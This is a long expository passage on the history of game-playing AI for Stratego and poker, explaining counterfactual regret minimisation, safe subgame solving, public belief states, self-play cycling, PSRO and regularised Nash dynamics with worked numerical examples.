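According to Schadd, De Boer's program searched only one turn ahead and put a great deal of expert knowledge into the function that scores positions. Schadd's program borrowed from this approach. A Miner, for example, could be worth anything from 10 to 200 points, depending on how many were left and what information the program had about the Bombs and the enemy Flag.

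Setting so many numbers by hand is slow, so two students at Utrecht tried to automate it with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many versions of a program, each with different settings, keeps the more successful ones, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. *Feasibility of Applying a Genetic Algorithm to Playing Stratego* (Tunru, 2012) reports a noticeable improvement, enough to match other programs, but Tunru thought the program would need more sophisticated techniques to challenge human players.

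A programmer can also write rules for bluffing, such as "if the Marshal is still hidden, chase a known Colonel with a Scout". But the program will then bluff every time the rule's conditions hold. A regular opponent will work this out after a few games and stop retreating, and in the bluffing game a player who always bluffs ends up with nothing.

Adding a random choice is of limited help, because the correct bluffing rate changes during the game. Suppose the rule has Blue bluff with half of its weak pieces, which is correct when strong and weak pieces are equally common. Later in the game, Blue has lost most of its strong pieces, and only one in five of its hidden pieces is strong. Only a third of its threats are then real, so Red does best to stand every time, and Blue loses 0.6 on average. Blue would have gained 0.2 by never bluffing, and 0.3 by bluffing with one weak piece in eight, which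 is now the correct rate. To write a rule that always bluffs at the correct rate, the programmer would have to work out in advance a different rate for every state of the opponent's knowledge.

### Reading the opponent

The counting method makes no distinction between pieces that have moved, whatever they have done since. Opponent modelling also considers the opponent's habits, as Blue did earlier with the piece that Red left beside the Major.

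Suppose the unknown piece in Schadd's example has just stepped next to the program's Major, which Blue has already identified, and the model gives this move a probability of 60% if the piece is a General or a Colonel, but only 10% if it is a Captain. Multiplying these rates by the earlier odds of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. Scaled to add up to one, these become probabilities of 29% for the General, 57% for a Colonel and 14% for a Captain. The expected value of attacking the piece with a Colonel therefore falls from +21 points to about −36.

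Schadd reports a win ratio of 55% for the opponent model that Stankiewicz and Schadd built for Stratego in 2009. That is a much larger gain than the faster search achieved, and it fits De Boer's remark about thinking backwards. But opponents can exploit a fixed model. A player who knows that the program expects Captains to keep away from Majors can move a Captain up to a Major without being attacked. Later programs instead learned their models of hidden pieces from self-play.

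Games between programs are a poor test of this weakness. If neither side looks for patterns in the other's bluffs, a program can be completely predictable and still win more than half its games.

### How strong the programs were

People who knew the programs agreed that they were weak. Satz (2011) wrote in the journal of the International Computer Games Association that the best ones occasionally beat average human players but had little chance against experts. He blamed designs copied from games like chess and called for a new approach built around managing information. Maastricht University's research page *Stratego* says that people can often beat Stratego programs easily, and attributes this to bluffing. De Boer, who had written one of the programs, said after playing DeepNash that no earlier program had come close to the level needed to beat an experienced human in a match.

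These are expert opinions, and a long series of rated games against people would be better evidence. DeepNash's results give them some indirect support, since people on the Gravon site sometimes beat it, while Probe and Master of the Flag each lost all 30 of their games against it.

Programs struggled even in Barrage, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side: the Flag, a Bomb, the Marshal, the General, a Miner, two Scouts and the Spy. Once a player's pieces are on the board, their ranks can be assigned in only 8!/2! = 20,160 ways, few enough for a computer to list. Yet Perolat and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Barrage programs based on tree search could not beat intermediate human players, so the enormous number of setups in the full game can't have been the only obstacle.

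## How poker was beaten, and why the method did not fit Stratego, 2007 to 2021

Working out by hand how often to bluff is practical only in very small games. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR finds the right frequencies through self-play, and they tested it on poker. The programs that later beat professional poker players all used some version of it.

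### Choosing actions by regret

Regret measures how much more a player would have earned by always choosing a particular action instead of following their policy. At each decision in a game against itself, a CFR program calculates what every legal action would score against the opponent's current policy. It subtracts the average score of its own policy and adds the difference to a running total for that action. The next policy uses only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, the program chooses at random.

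Suppose a poker player faces a bet and can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more). The player already has 4 chips in the pot, so folding always scores −4. In the first iteration, the policy chooses each action with probability one third. Against the opponent's current policy, calling would earn 1 chip on average and raising would earn 3, so the player's policy averages (−4 + 1 + 3)/3 = 0. Subtracting that average from each action's score gives regrets of −4, +1 and +3. The positive regrets add up to 4, so the next policy calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time.

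The opponent has been learning too. In the second iteration, calling earns 2 chips and raising loses 2, so the player's policy averages ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score of each action | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Second policy | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Score of each action | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Regret | −3 | +3 | −1 |
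| Total regret so far | −7 | +4 | +2 |
| Third policy | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A real hand has many decisions, and a change at one of them affects how often the player reaches the others. CFR therefore multiplies each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that decision if the player always tried to reach it. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption about the player. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decisions, so a program can apply the simple rule above to each decision on its own.

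The policy from any single iteration may be poor. In the example, the player goes from raising three quarters of the time to raising one third of the time. What approaches equilibrium is the average of all the policies, and the reason takes only a few lines. As before, u(r, b) is Red's average result when Red plays r against Blue's b. Let r̄ and b̄ be the two players' average strategies after many iterations, and let A be Red's average result over those iterations. Suppose neither player has an average regret above a small number ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Red more than A + ε against the policies Blue used. Facing those policies one after another gives the same average result as facing b̄, so

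u(r, b̄) ≤ A + ε for every r.

The same argument for Blue gives

u(r̄, b) ≥ A − ε for every b.

If Red plays r̄ and Blue plays b̄, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies, so the pair is close to a Nash equilibrium. The guaranteed limit on ε shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so a hundred times as many iterations make it ten times smaller. In the endgame with two possible Flag squares, Red and Blue can keep switching between left and right in response to each other while their average strategies approach half left and half right.

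### Limit hold'em and the trouble with no-limit

Zinkevich and colleagues started with two-player limit hold'em, where every bet has a fixed size. It has about 3 × 10^14 information sets, too many for their computers. They reduced this to 57 million by sorting similar hands into ten groups, or buckets, in each betting round and making the program play every hand in a bucket the same way. After two billion iterations, which took four processors less than 14 days, the strategy would lose only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to its strongest possible opponent, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand. But the researchers could measure this only inside the simplified game, and an opponent who treated hands in the same bucket differently might have won more.

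Cepheus, built at the University of Alberta, removed that doubt in 2015 by solving limit hold'em without buckets. It used CFR+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero. In the example above, folding would have a total of 0 instead of −7, so the program would start folding as soon as folding became worthwhile. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Against the final strategy, even the best possible opponent could win an average of just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand. This figure is more informative than a match score because it applies to every possible opponent.

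No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points. Programs had to reduce these to about 10^14 by grouping hands and bet sizes, which weakened their play. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a harsher test, in which a specialised opponent could read the exact probabilities in a program's strategy. This opponent beat four programs of this type by more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every time. Two of the four were top programs from the 2016 computer poker competition.

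### Solving part of a game during play

A poker program could avoid grouping hands by solving only the part of the game it has reached, much as a chess program searches from the current position. But the right strategy there can depend on parts of the game that the players never reached.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin that only one player, here called Blue, can see. Blue can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it shows heads and losing $0.50 if it shows tails. Or Blue can play, and Red then guesses which side is up. Red wins $1 from Blue if the guess is correct and loses $1 if it is wrong.

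The guessing part on its own treats heads and tails alike, so Red might guess each half the time. Blue would then sell every heads for $0.50 and play every tails for an average of nothing, gaining an average of $0.25 a game. Red does better to guess heads only a quarter of the time. Blue then gains an average of $0.50 by playing heads and loses an average of $0.50 by playing tails, the same as by selling, and breaks even overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, Red should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing part would be unchanged.

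Red can find this strategy without analysing the whole game again, because it only needs to know what Blue would earn by selling in each case, which is $0.50 if the coin lands heads and −$0.50 if it lands tails. Red has to make sure that playing earns Blue no more than selling would. Let h be the probability that Red guesses heads. If the coin lands heads, playing earns Blue 1 − 2h dollars on average, so h must be at least ¼. If it lands tails, playing earns Blue 2h − 1 dollars on average, so h must be at most ¼. Red should therefore guess heads with probability ¼.

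Some earlier poker programs assumed that the opponent had followed a strategy computed in advance, a shortcut that Brown and Sandholm call unsafe solving. Suppose that strategy has Blue play three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Then 60% of the coins Blue plays show heads, and a solver that relies on this figure always guesses heads. Blue can respond by selling whenever the coin lands heads and playing whenever it lands tails, which earns an average of $0.75.

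A safe solver gives the opponent an extra choice at the start of the part of the game it is solving. With each possible hand, the opponent can either enter that part or take a fixed payoff equal to what the hand was worth under the earlier solution. If a new strategy lets some hand earn more than its fixed payoff, the opponent will enter with that hand and profit, so the solver has to look for a strategy that prevents this for every hand at once.

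### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, solved part of the game again at every decision. Between decisions it kept two lists. One gave the probability that DeepStack held each possible hand, given how it had played, and the other gave the amount the opponent could expect to earn with each hand. It did not need to keep an estimate of the opponent's hand.

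DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of what followed, rather than calculating to the end of the hand. The network took the size of the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and returned a value for each of those hands. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved.

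In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries and won by 0.492 big blinds per hand. Only 11 of the players finished the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the specialised opponent that had beaten older programs heavily, although that test can only find weaknesses and can't rule them out.

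Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017. Four of the best specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days, for a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a program with three parts. The first computed a strategy for a simplified game, called the blueprint. The second replaced the blueprint from the third betting round onwards, using a safe solver that considered every hand separately. The third added branches to the blueprint for bets it had left out, choosing them based on the bets the human players had made.

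Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the early betting rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) offered a way to stop early that needed less computation, and Pluribus used the same approach in 2019. Where its search stopped, each player could choose among several precomputed ways of playing the rest of the hand. This discouraged strategies that worked only if opponents continued in one particular way.

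Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. CFR's proof and the guarantee that equilibrium play gives both apply only to games between two players with opposed interests. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its record against people, which is good evidence of strength but weaker evidence of how it would do against opponents who had studied it.

### Making beliefs part of the position

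DeepStack's network needed the probabilities of the hands each player might hold, because a poker situation has no fixed value without them. Those probabilities and the public facts together make up a public belief state.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose a referee holds the cards and the players can't see even their own. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each of the 52 cards. The referee looks at the player's real card, picks an action using the probabilities for that card, and announces the action. Both players can then work out how likely that player is to have each card.

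The referee's version is strategically the same game as the original, provided the players in the original know each other's policies, but its players have no private information. The position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. Like a chess position, such a position has a single value for each player under equilibrium play, so a program can search forward from it.

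The earlier bluffing game shows how a position has a value once the players' beliefs are specified. Blue has threatened Red's Colonel with a hidden piece, and q is the probability that the piece is strong. Blue gains 1 if Red retreats and an average of 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3 if Red stands, so the position is worth the smaller of these two amounts. It is worth 0 at q = ½ and 1 at q = ⅔ or above, even though the pieces on the board are the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a network valuing such positions must receive both players' beliefs as input.

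ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, learned these values through self-play. It solved a small part of the game with CFR, using its network to value the positions where the search stopped, then trained the network on the solution. It moved on to one of those positions and repeated the process until the hand ended. Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training on random situations to learning Go from randomly placed stones. When they trained a network on random beliefs in a smaller version of hold'em, it learned nothing useful.

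In a real match, the opponent's policy is unknown, so ReBeL had to assume one. Always assuming the final policy from its own calculation could have made it predictable, like Red's program in the bluffing game. ReBeL instead stopped its calculation at a random iteration and assumed both players were using the policies from that iteration. It might retreat every time in one search and stand every time in another, but over many searches the frequencies approach those of an equilibrium.

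ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four specialists against Libratus, and won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 69. It also beat Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker competition, by 45 thousandths. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes Slumbot as the strongest available poker program that doesn't solve parts of the game during play.

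### One program for chess and poker

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of search to games with and without hidden information. The program starts with a small search tree of public situations, then alternates between updating the regrets throughout the tree and adding new situations where play seems most likely to go. As in DeepStack, a safe solver keeps each new solution consistent with the previous one.

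Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3.1 million hands. Its margin was much smaller than ReBeL's, but the same algorithm also played strong chess and Go. It won only two of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, DeepMind's specialist program for games without hidden information.

The result in Scotland Yard was probably more relevant to Stratego. In this board game, detectives chase a fugitive, Mr X, around a map of London for up to 24 rounds. They can see whether he takes a taxi, a bus or the underground, but they see his location only in certain rounds. Each move therefore gives evidence about where he is, and planning several moves ahead matters more than in poker.

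The strongest earlier program, PimBot, used a version of the method of guessing, searching and averaging that Stratego programmers had also tried. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot using 400 simulations per search, while PimBot used 10 million. PimBot played no better with 10 million simulations than with one million, which suggests that more guesses would not have helped it.

Scotland Yard involves long-range planning and moves that give away information, but it has very little hidden information. Mr X must be at one of 199 stations, which is fewer than the number of possible hold'em hands.

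### A probability for every setup

A public belief state needs 1,326 probabilities per player in hold'em and about 1.4 × 10^33 per player at the start of Stratego. A computer reading a billion probabilities per second would take about 4 × 10^16 years to read one player's list once, roughly three million times the age of the universe. CFR would have to go through such lists repeatedly and also keep a running total for every legal move with every setup.

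Brown and colleagues acknowledged this limit in ReBeL. They wrote that the input to its networks grows in proportion to the number of private states, which rules out games with a lot of strategy and little common knowledge, such as Recon Chess, a form of chess in which players can't see most of the opponent's moves. Schmid and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in Student of Games and suggested that a program might work with a sample of the possibilities. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) explains why sampling is difficult: safe search has to start from every history consistent with the public information. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), Sokota, Farina and colleagues looked for a form of search that avoids listing the possibilities, an approach that later proved important in Stratego.

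The list gets shorter as a game goes on, and a computer could easily store the 151,200 arrangements of the late position described earlier. But a program that could search only such positions would need another way to play the first few hundred turns.

Keeping separate odds for each piece would also require far fewer numbers, since 40 pieces and 12 types need only 480 probabilities. But a program can't reconstruct the full belief from these. Suppose the Flag must be one of two pieces, each with a probability of one half. A program that treated the two pieces as independent would give a probability of one quarter to both being the Flag and one quarter to neither.

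### Why buckets work better in poker

Poker programs had coped with large numbers of hands by grouping them, which raises the question of whether a Stratego program could do the same with setups. Grouping works in poker because a hand's value depends largely on its chance of winning when the players show their cards. Brown and Sandholm point out that a king-high flush (five cards of one suit, the highest a king) differs little from a queen-high flush. For its blueprint, Libratus sorted 55 million possible hands in the third betting round into 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion in the fourth round into 1.25 million.

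A good measure of similarity can also reflect how a hand may develop. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands by the average square of their final chance of winning. A hand certain to finish with a 50% chance scores 0.5² = 0.25. A hand equally likely to finish with a 90% or a 10% chance has the same average chance but scores (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The second hand is more useful because its owner will later know whether to bet or fold.

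Stratego setups have no comparable measure of strength. Two setups may match on 38 of 40 pieces, with only the Flag and a Bomb swapped, but an attack that wins the game against one may lose it against the other. Even swapping a Captain and a Lieutenant could decide a battle 300 turns later. Whether a difference matters depends on where the opponent goes and what they learn, so a program can't safely ignore it at the start.

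Stratego's rules also make it harder to group setups into buckets. In poker, a player can fold, call or raise with any hand, so one policy can serve a whole bucket. In Stratego, the same square may hold a Captain in one setup and a Bomb, which can't move, in another, so the two setups can't share a policy without some adjustment.

Even with a good measure of similarity, reducing Stratego's setups to the number of hold'em hands would require putting about 10^30 setups in each bucket. If the buckets were a billion times smaller, there would be more than a trillion of them. Libratus, by comparison, averaged about 1,900 hands per bucket in its coarsest round, and used those buckets only for rough estimates.

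### Public belief states in 2026

Researchers still use public belief states for games with short lists of possibilities. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies CFR to a competitive form of Pokémon in which players secretly choose some of the creatures they will use. The program has to consider at most 15 selections by the opponent. It simplifies the problem further by assuming that the opponent already knows the program's hidden choices. This makes its strategy cautious, since it never tries to exploit what the opponent doesn't know. The same assumption would weaken play far more in Stratego, where much of a Marshal's value can come from being hidden.

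Other work has tried to simplify the search. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) lists several awkward features of the poker methods. Safe solvers like DeepStack's need separate estimates of the payoffs the opponent can take instead of entering the part of the game being solved. ReBeL has to use the same number of search iterations in a match as in training, and can't search again within a part it has already solved.

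It proposes regularisation instead, a penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference policy. In the bluffing game, Red can be indifferent between retreating and standing, so a new search may return any mixture of the two. With the penalty, only one mixture is best for each set of beliefs, so a new search will find the same one as before.

Gravel, a search method from 2026, applies this idea to no-limit hold'em. It did significantly better against Slumbot than ReBeL or Student of Games did, using a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. But it still searches over public belief states, so using it for full Stratego would require the same list of about 10^33 setups.

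## Why programs that learn by self-play go in circles, and how regularisation stops it, 2015 to 2021

A program can avoid searching over the 10^33 setups by training a neural network on games against itself. The network takes in what one player can see and returns a probability for each legal move. But simple self-play often fails to settle on a strategy when the best one is mixed.

### Beating the last version

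Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can go in circles. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock, and each new version is trained to beat the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but none gets any closer to the game's only equilibrium, which is to choose at random and play each move a third of the time.

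*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces this to self-play's assumption that a version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption works well enough in chess and Go but fails in the bluffing game described earlier, where Blue's bluffs and Red's replies can cycle in the same way.

Learning in smaller steps doesn't help. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in a program that plays against itself. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. Paper earns r − s and scissors earn p − r. A gradual learner raises the probability of moves that do better than average. In one standard version, the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each probability grows at a rate equal to that move's advantage over the average, which is zero here:

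d(log r)/dt = s − p, d(log p)/dt = r − s, d(log s)/dt = p − r.

The three rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. At equilibrium it is 1/27. A program that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has a product of 1/32, so it circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it. A real program learns in steps of finite size, so the product shrinks a little with each step and the policy spirals outwards.

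Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this cycling occurs for a whole family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Such a learner keeps a running total of what each move would have earned and favours the best moves, with a penalty for concentrating on too few. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, then from almost every starting point, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. These learners already use regularisation, but only to smooth their own choices. This regularisation leaves the game's payoffs unchanged and does not stop the cycling.

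Policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that led to better results than expected, have the same weakness. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) reports that one such method, designed for games with hidden information, circles the equilibrium in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

### The average settles, but the policy doesn't

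In all these cases, the average policy over many cycles approaches equilibrium. The same is true of CFR, the method behind the poker programs, but CFR's current policy can fail to converge, as *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) shows for rock-paper-scissors.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, illustrates the contrast. Each player always chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 900 games, a player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best reply to that average gains only about 0.02 a game. But the last 59 choices were all scissors, so an opponent who noticed could have won nearly all of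 those games.

Even the average can be slow to approach equilibrium. Wang constructed a game with ten moves per player in which getting ten times closer takes roughly a thousand times as many steps. CFR is guaranteed to need no more than a hundred times as many.

A program that stores its policy in a table can average its past policies by keeping running totals. A neural network stores its policy in its weights, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their behaviour. In their work on DeepNash, Perolat and colleagues describe the two usual solutions. A program can store every past network, which takes a lot of memory, or train another network to imitate the average, which introduces errors.

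The average must also weight each policy by how often it reaches a given situation. Suppose one policy reaches a position in 80% of its games and always attacks there, while another reaches it in 20% and never attacks. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will attack in 80% of the games that reach the position, so the averaged policy must attack there 80% of the time, not 50%.

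### Two networks and two memories

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to learn the best reply to how the opponent has been playing. The second learns to copy everything the first has done since training began, so it approximates the average of the first network's strategies over that time.

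If both players always used their average network, the best-reply network would never produce any moves for the average network to copy. Each player therefore uses its best-reply network in about one game in ten and its average network in the rest. Each also stores recent play, for training the best-reply network, and a random sample of that network's moves from the whole of training, for the average network to copy. When Heinrich and Silver replaced that sample with a window of recent moves, learning diverged.

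Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc poker, a tiny game with six cards and two betting rounds. It reached an exploitability of 0.06, measured in units of a player's compulsory opening bet. DQN, a reinforcement learning method that had done well on Atari video games, stayed far from equilibrium, and so did the average of its past policies. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to DQN's training data, which came from one narrow style of play at a time.

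In limit hold'em, the method lost to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for folding every hand. That was a good result for a program with no hand-made buckets, but it used a lot of memory. In Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets, its sample of past moves held two million entries, or about 2,000 per information set. Stratego has far too many situations for that, so the network would have had to generalise from a very thin sample.

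### Keeping the old versions

Another remedy is to keep the old policies and train against a mixture of them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a version called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The program plays its stored policies against each other and records the average results in a table. It treats the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and computes that game's equilibrium. It then trains a new policy to beat the equilibrium mixture, adds it to the collection and starts again.

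In rock-paper-scissors, a program whose collection starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so the program then adds scissors. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. The program stops going in circles because it kept rock when it added scissors.

But the collection may have to be huge. PSRO randomises only once, when it picks a policy for the whole game, whereas a Stratego player needs to be unpredictable repeatedly. A player with ten separate two-way choices already has 1,024 possible plans. An equilibrium may need only a few of them, and McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, suggest that this is why PSRO does well in some large games. Each new policy also needs a full training run, which can't begin until the previous run has finished.

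Researchers had tried to speed this up by training several policies at once. To encourage variety, Balduzzi and colleagues trained each policy only against those it could already beat or tie. McAleer and colleagues showed that this can fail in a simple game. They added a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that earns 0.4 against each of the other three, so the best strategy is always to play it. Once the collection contains rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth move earns only 0.4, so rock remains the better choice. The same happens for paper and scissors, and training stops without finding the fourth move.

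Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at the same time, arranged in a queue. The policy at the front trains against the equilibrium mixture of the finished policies. The one behind it trains against a mixture that also includes the front policy, and so on. When the front policy stops improving, the program freezes it, adds it to the finished collection and starts a new policy at the back. The others move up with much of their training already done. The front policy always faces a fixed set of opponents, so the method keeps PSRO's guarantee of reaching equilibrium, provided each policy is a best reply when the program freezes it.

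### Pipeline PSRO plays Barrage

McAleer and colleagues tried this on Barrage, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The board, moves, battles and ways to win are the same as in the full game. Each player may put pieces anywhere on their nearest four rows, which leaves 32 of those 40 squares empty. Scouts therefore have open lines to move along from the first turn. Each player has only one Bomb, which is not enough to wall in the Flag.

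There are about 77 million ways to choose the eight squares and 20,160 ways to arrange the pieces on them, or about 1.6 × 10^12 setups. McAleer and colleagues put the game tree at about 10^50. After 820,000 training games, their program had a winning record against every existing program that could play Barrage:

| Opponent | Pipeline PSRO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 81% |
| Celsius | 70% |
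| Vixen | 69% |
| Celsius1.1 | 65% |
| Average | 71% |

This was progress, since the program had learned the game without hand-written rules. But the four opponents were weak even compared with intermediate human players, and McAleer and colleagues reported no games against people. Each new policy gained less against the existing mixture than earlier ones had, which suggests that exploitability was falling. These gains don't establish how far it fell, because a better-trained opponent might have gained more.

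Researchers still work on population methods. AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft, used one inspired by PSRO. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies. But for Stratego, making a single policy converge was more successful.

### Changing what the game pays

Perolat, Munos and colleagues changed the game's rewards so that the current policy would converge without averaging (*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, 2020). Their method later became known as Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD.

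Each player has a reference policy. Write π(a) for the probability that a player's current policy gives to move a, and μ(a) for the probability that the reference gives it. The same letters with a dash stand for the opponent. If the game pays the player r, the modified reward is

r − η log(π(a)/μ(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/μ′(a′)),

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. Suppose η is 0.2. A player who chooses a move that the current policy plays twice as often as the reference does pays 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. If the policy plays the move half as often as the reference does, the player receives 0.14 instead. Averaged over all the player's moves, the charge is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy matches the reference.

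Whatever is subtracted from one player's reward is added to the other's, so the game is still zero-sum. The amount a player gains this way is the same for every move, so it doesn't affect which move they should choose.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the regularisation penalty is enough to stop the circling when the reference strategy plays each move a third of the time. Any move that a player uses more than a third of the time becomes less attractive, and any move used less than that becomes more attractive. The product of the three probabilities, r × p × s, was constant without the penalty but now rises until it reaches 1/27.

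That example is too easy, because the reference was already the equilibrium. With any other reference, the policy settles somewhere between the reference and the equilibrium. R-NaD therefore repeats three steps. It modifies the reward using the current reference, lets the policy learn until it settles, and then makes the settled policy the new reference. The penalty is zero at the new reference, so the next round can move the policy further.

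### Two rounds of biased rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, rock beating scissors is worth 1 and the other two wins are worth a third each. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) uses these payoffs in a three-player version. With two players, the equilibrium is 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors. Against this mix, rock earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.6 × ⅓ = 0, and paper and scissors also average zero.

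Let both players start with a reference of one third each, and let η be 0.2. The policy stops changing when all three moves have the same modified payoff, because the learner then has no reason to prefer one. This happens at about 34% rock, 50% paper and 15% scissors:

| Move | Reference | Settled policy | Payoff against this policy | Charge | Payoff minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 33.3% | 34.2% | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
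| Paper | 33.3% | 50.4% | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Scissors | 33.3% | 15.4% | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

Paper is the best move in the original game, but playing it more often than the reference loses more than it gains. The bonus makes scissors, otherwise a bad move, as good as the others.

In the second round the settled policy becomes the reference. Playing paper half the time is now free, and the bonus for scissors has gone. The policy settles at 24% rock, 62% paper and 13% scissors. Further rounds take it in a shrinking spiral towards the equilibrium:

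| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from equilibrium | Best opponent's gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.148 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 34.2% | 50.4% | 15.4% | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 62.4% | 13.3% | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 16.0% | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 17.1% | 63.2% | 19.6% | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 18.4% | 60.2% | 21.4% | 0.001 | 0.017 |

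The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It falls in every round, as it must in theory. Exploitability doesn't have to fall every round, and it rises slightly in round 4.

A larger η makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the program needs more rounds. With η at 1 instead of 0.2, the first round would end at about 39% rock, 35% paper and 26% scissors, still far from 60% paper.

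The method works even from a very bad starting point. Perolat and colleagues later illustrated it with matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the endgame with two possible Flag squares. In the endgame's terms, both players start with a reference strategy of choosing left 99.9% of the time. After one round, with η at 0.2, the attacker still strikes left 89.6% of the time, but the hider uses the left square only 26.3% of the time.

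### What the proofs cover

Mertikopoulos and colleagues had proved that learners cycle in games where each player moves once, if the equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. Perolat, Munos and colleagues began by extending this result to games with many turns and hidden information, under the same condition.

They then proved that the modified reward makes the policy converge within a round. If learning is continuous and exact, the distance to the settled policy shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt), where t is the learning time. This version of the method divides the penalty at each decision by the probability that the opponent's play leads there. Those probabilities are tiny in a long game, so dividing by them would make estimates from sampled games extremely erratic. They also gave a version without the division for two-player zero-sum games, which DeepNash uses. It still converges,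 but its guaranteed speed depends on the probability that the opponent's play leads to the least likely situation. In Stratego that guarantee would be practically worthless, although actual learning may be much faster.

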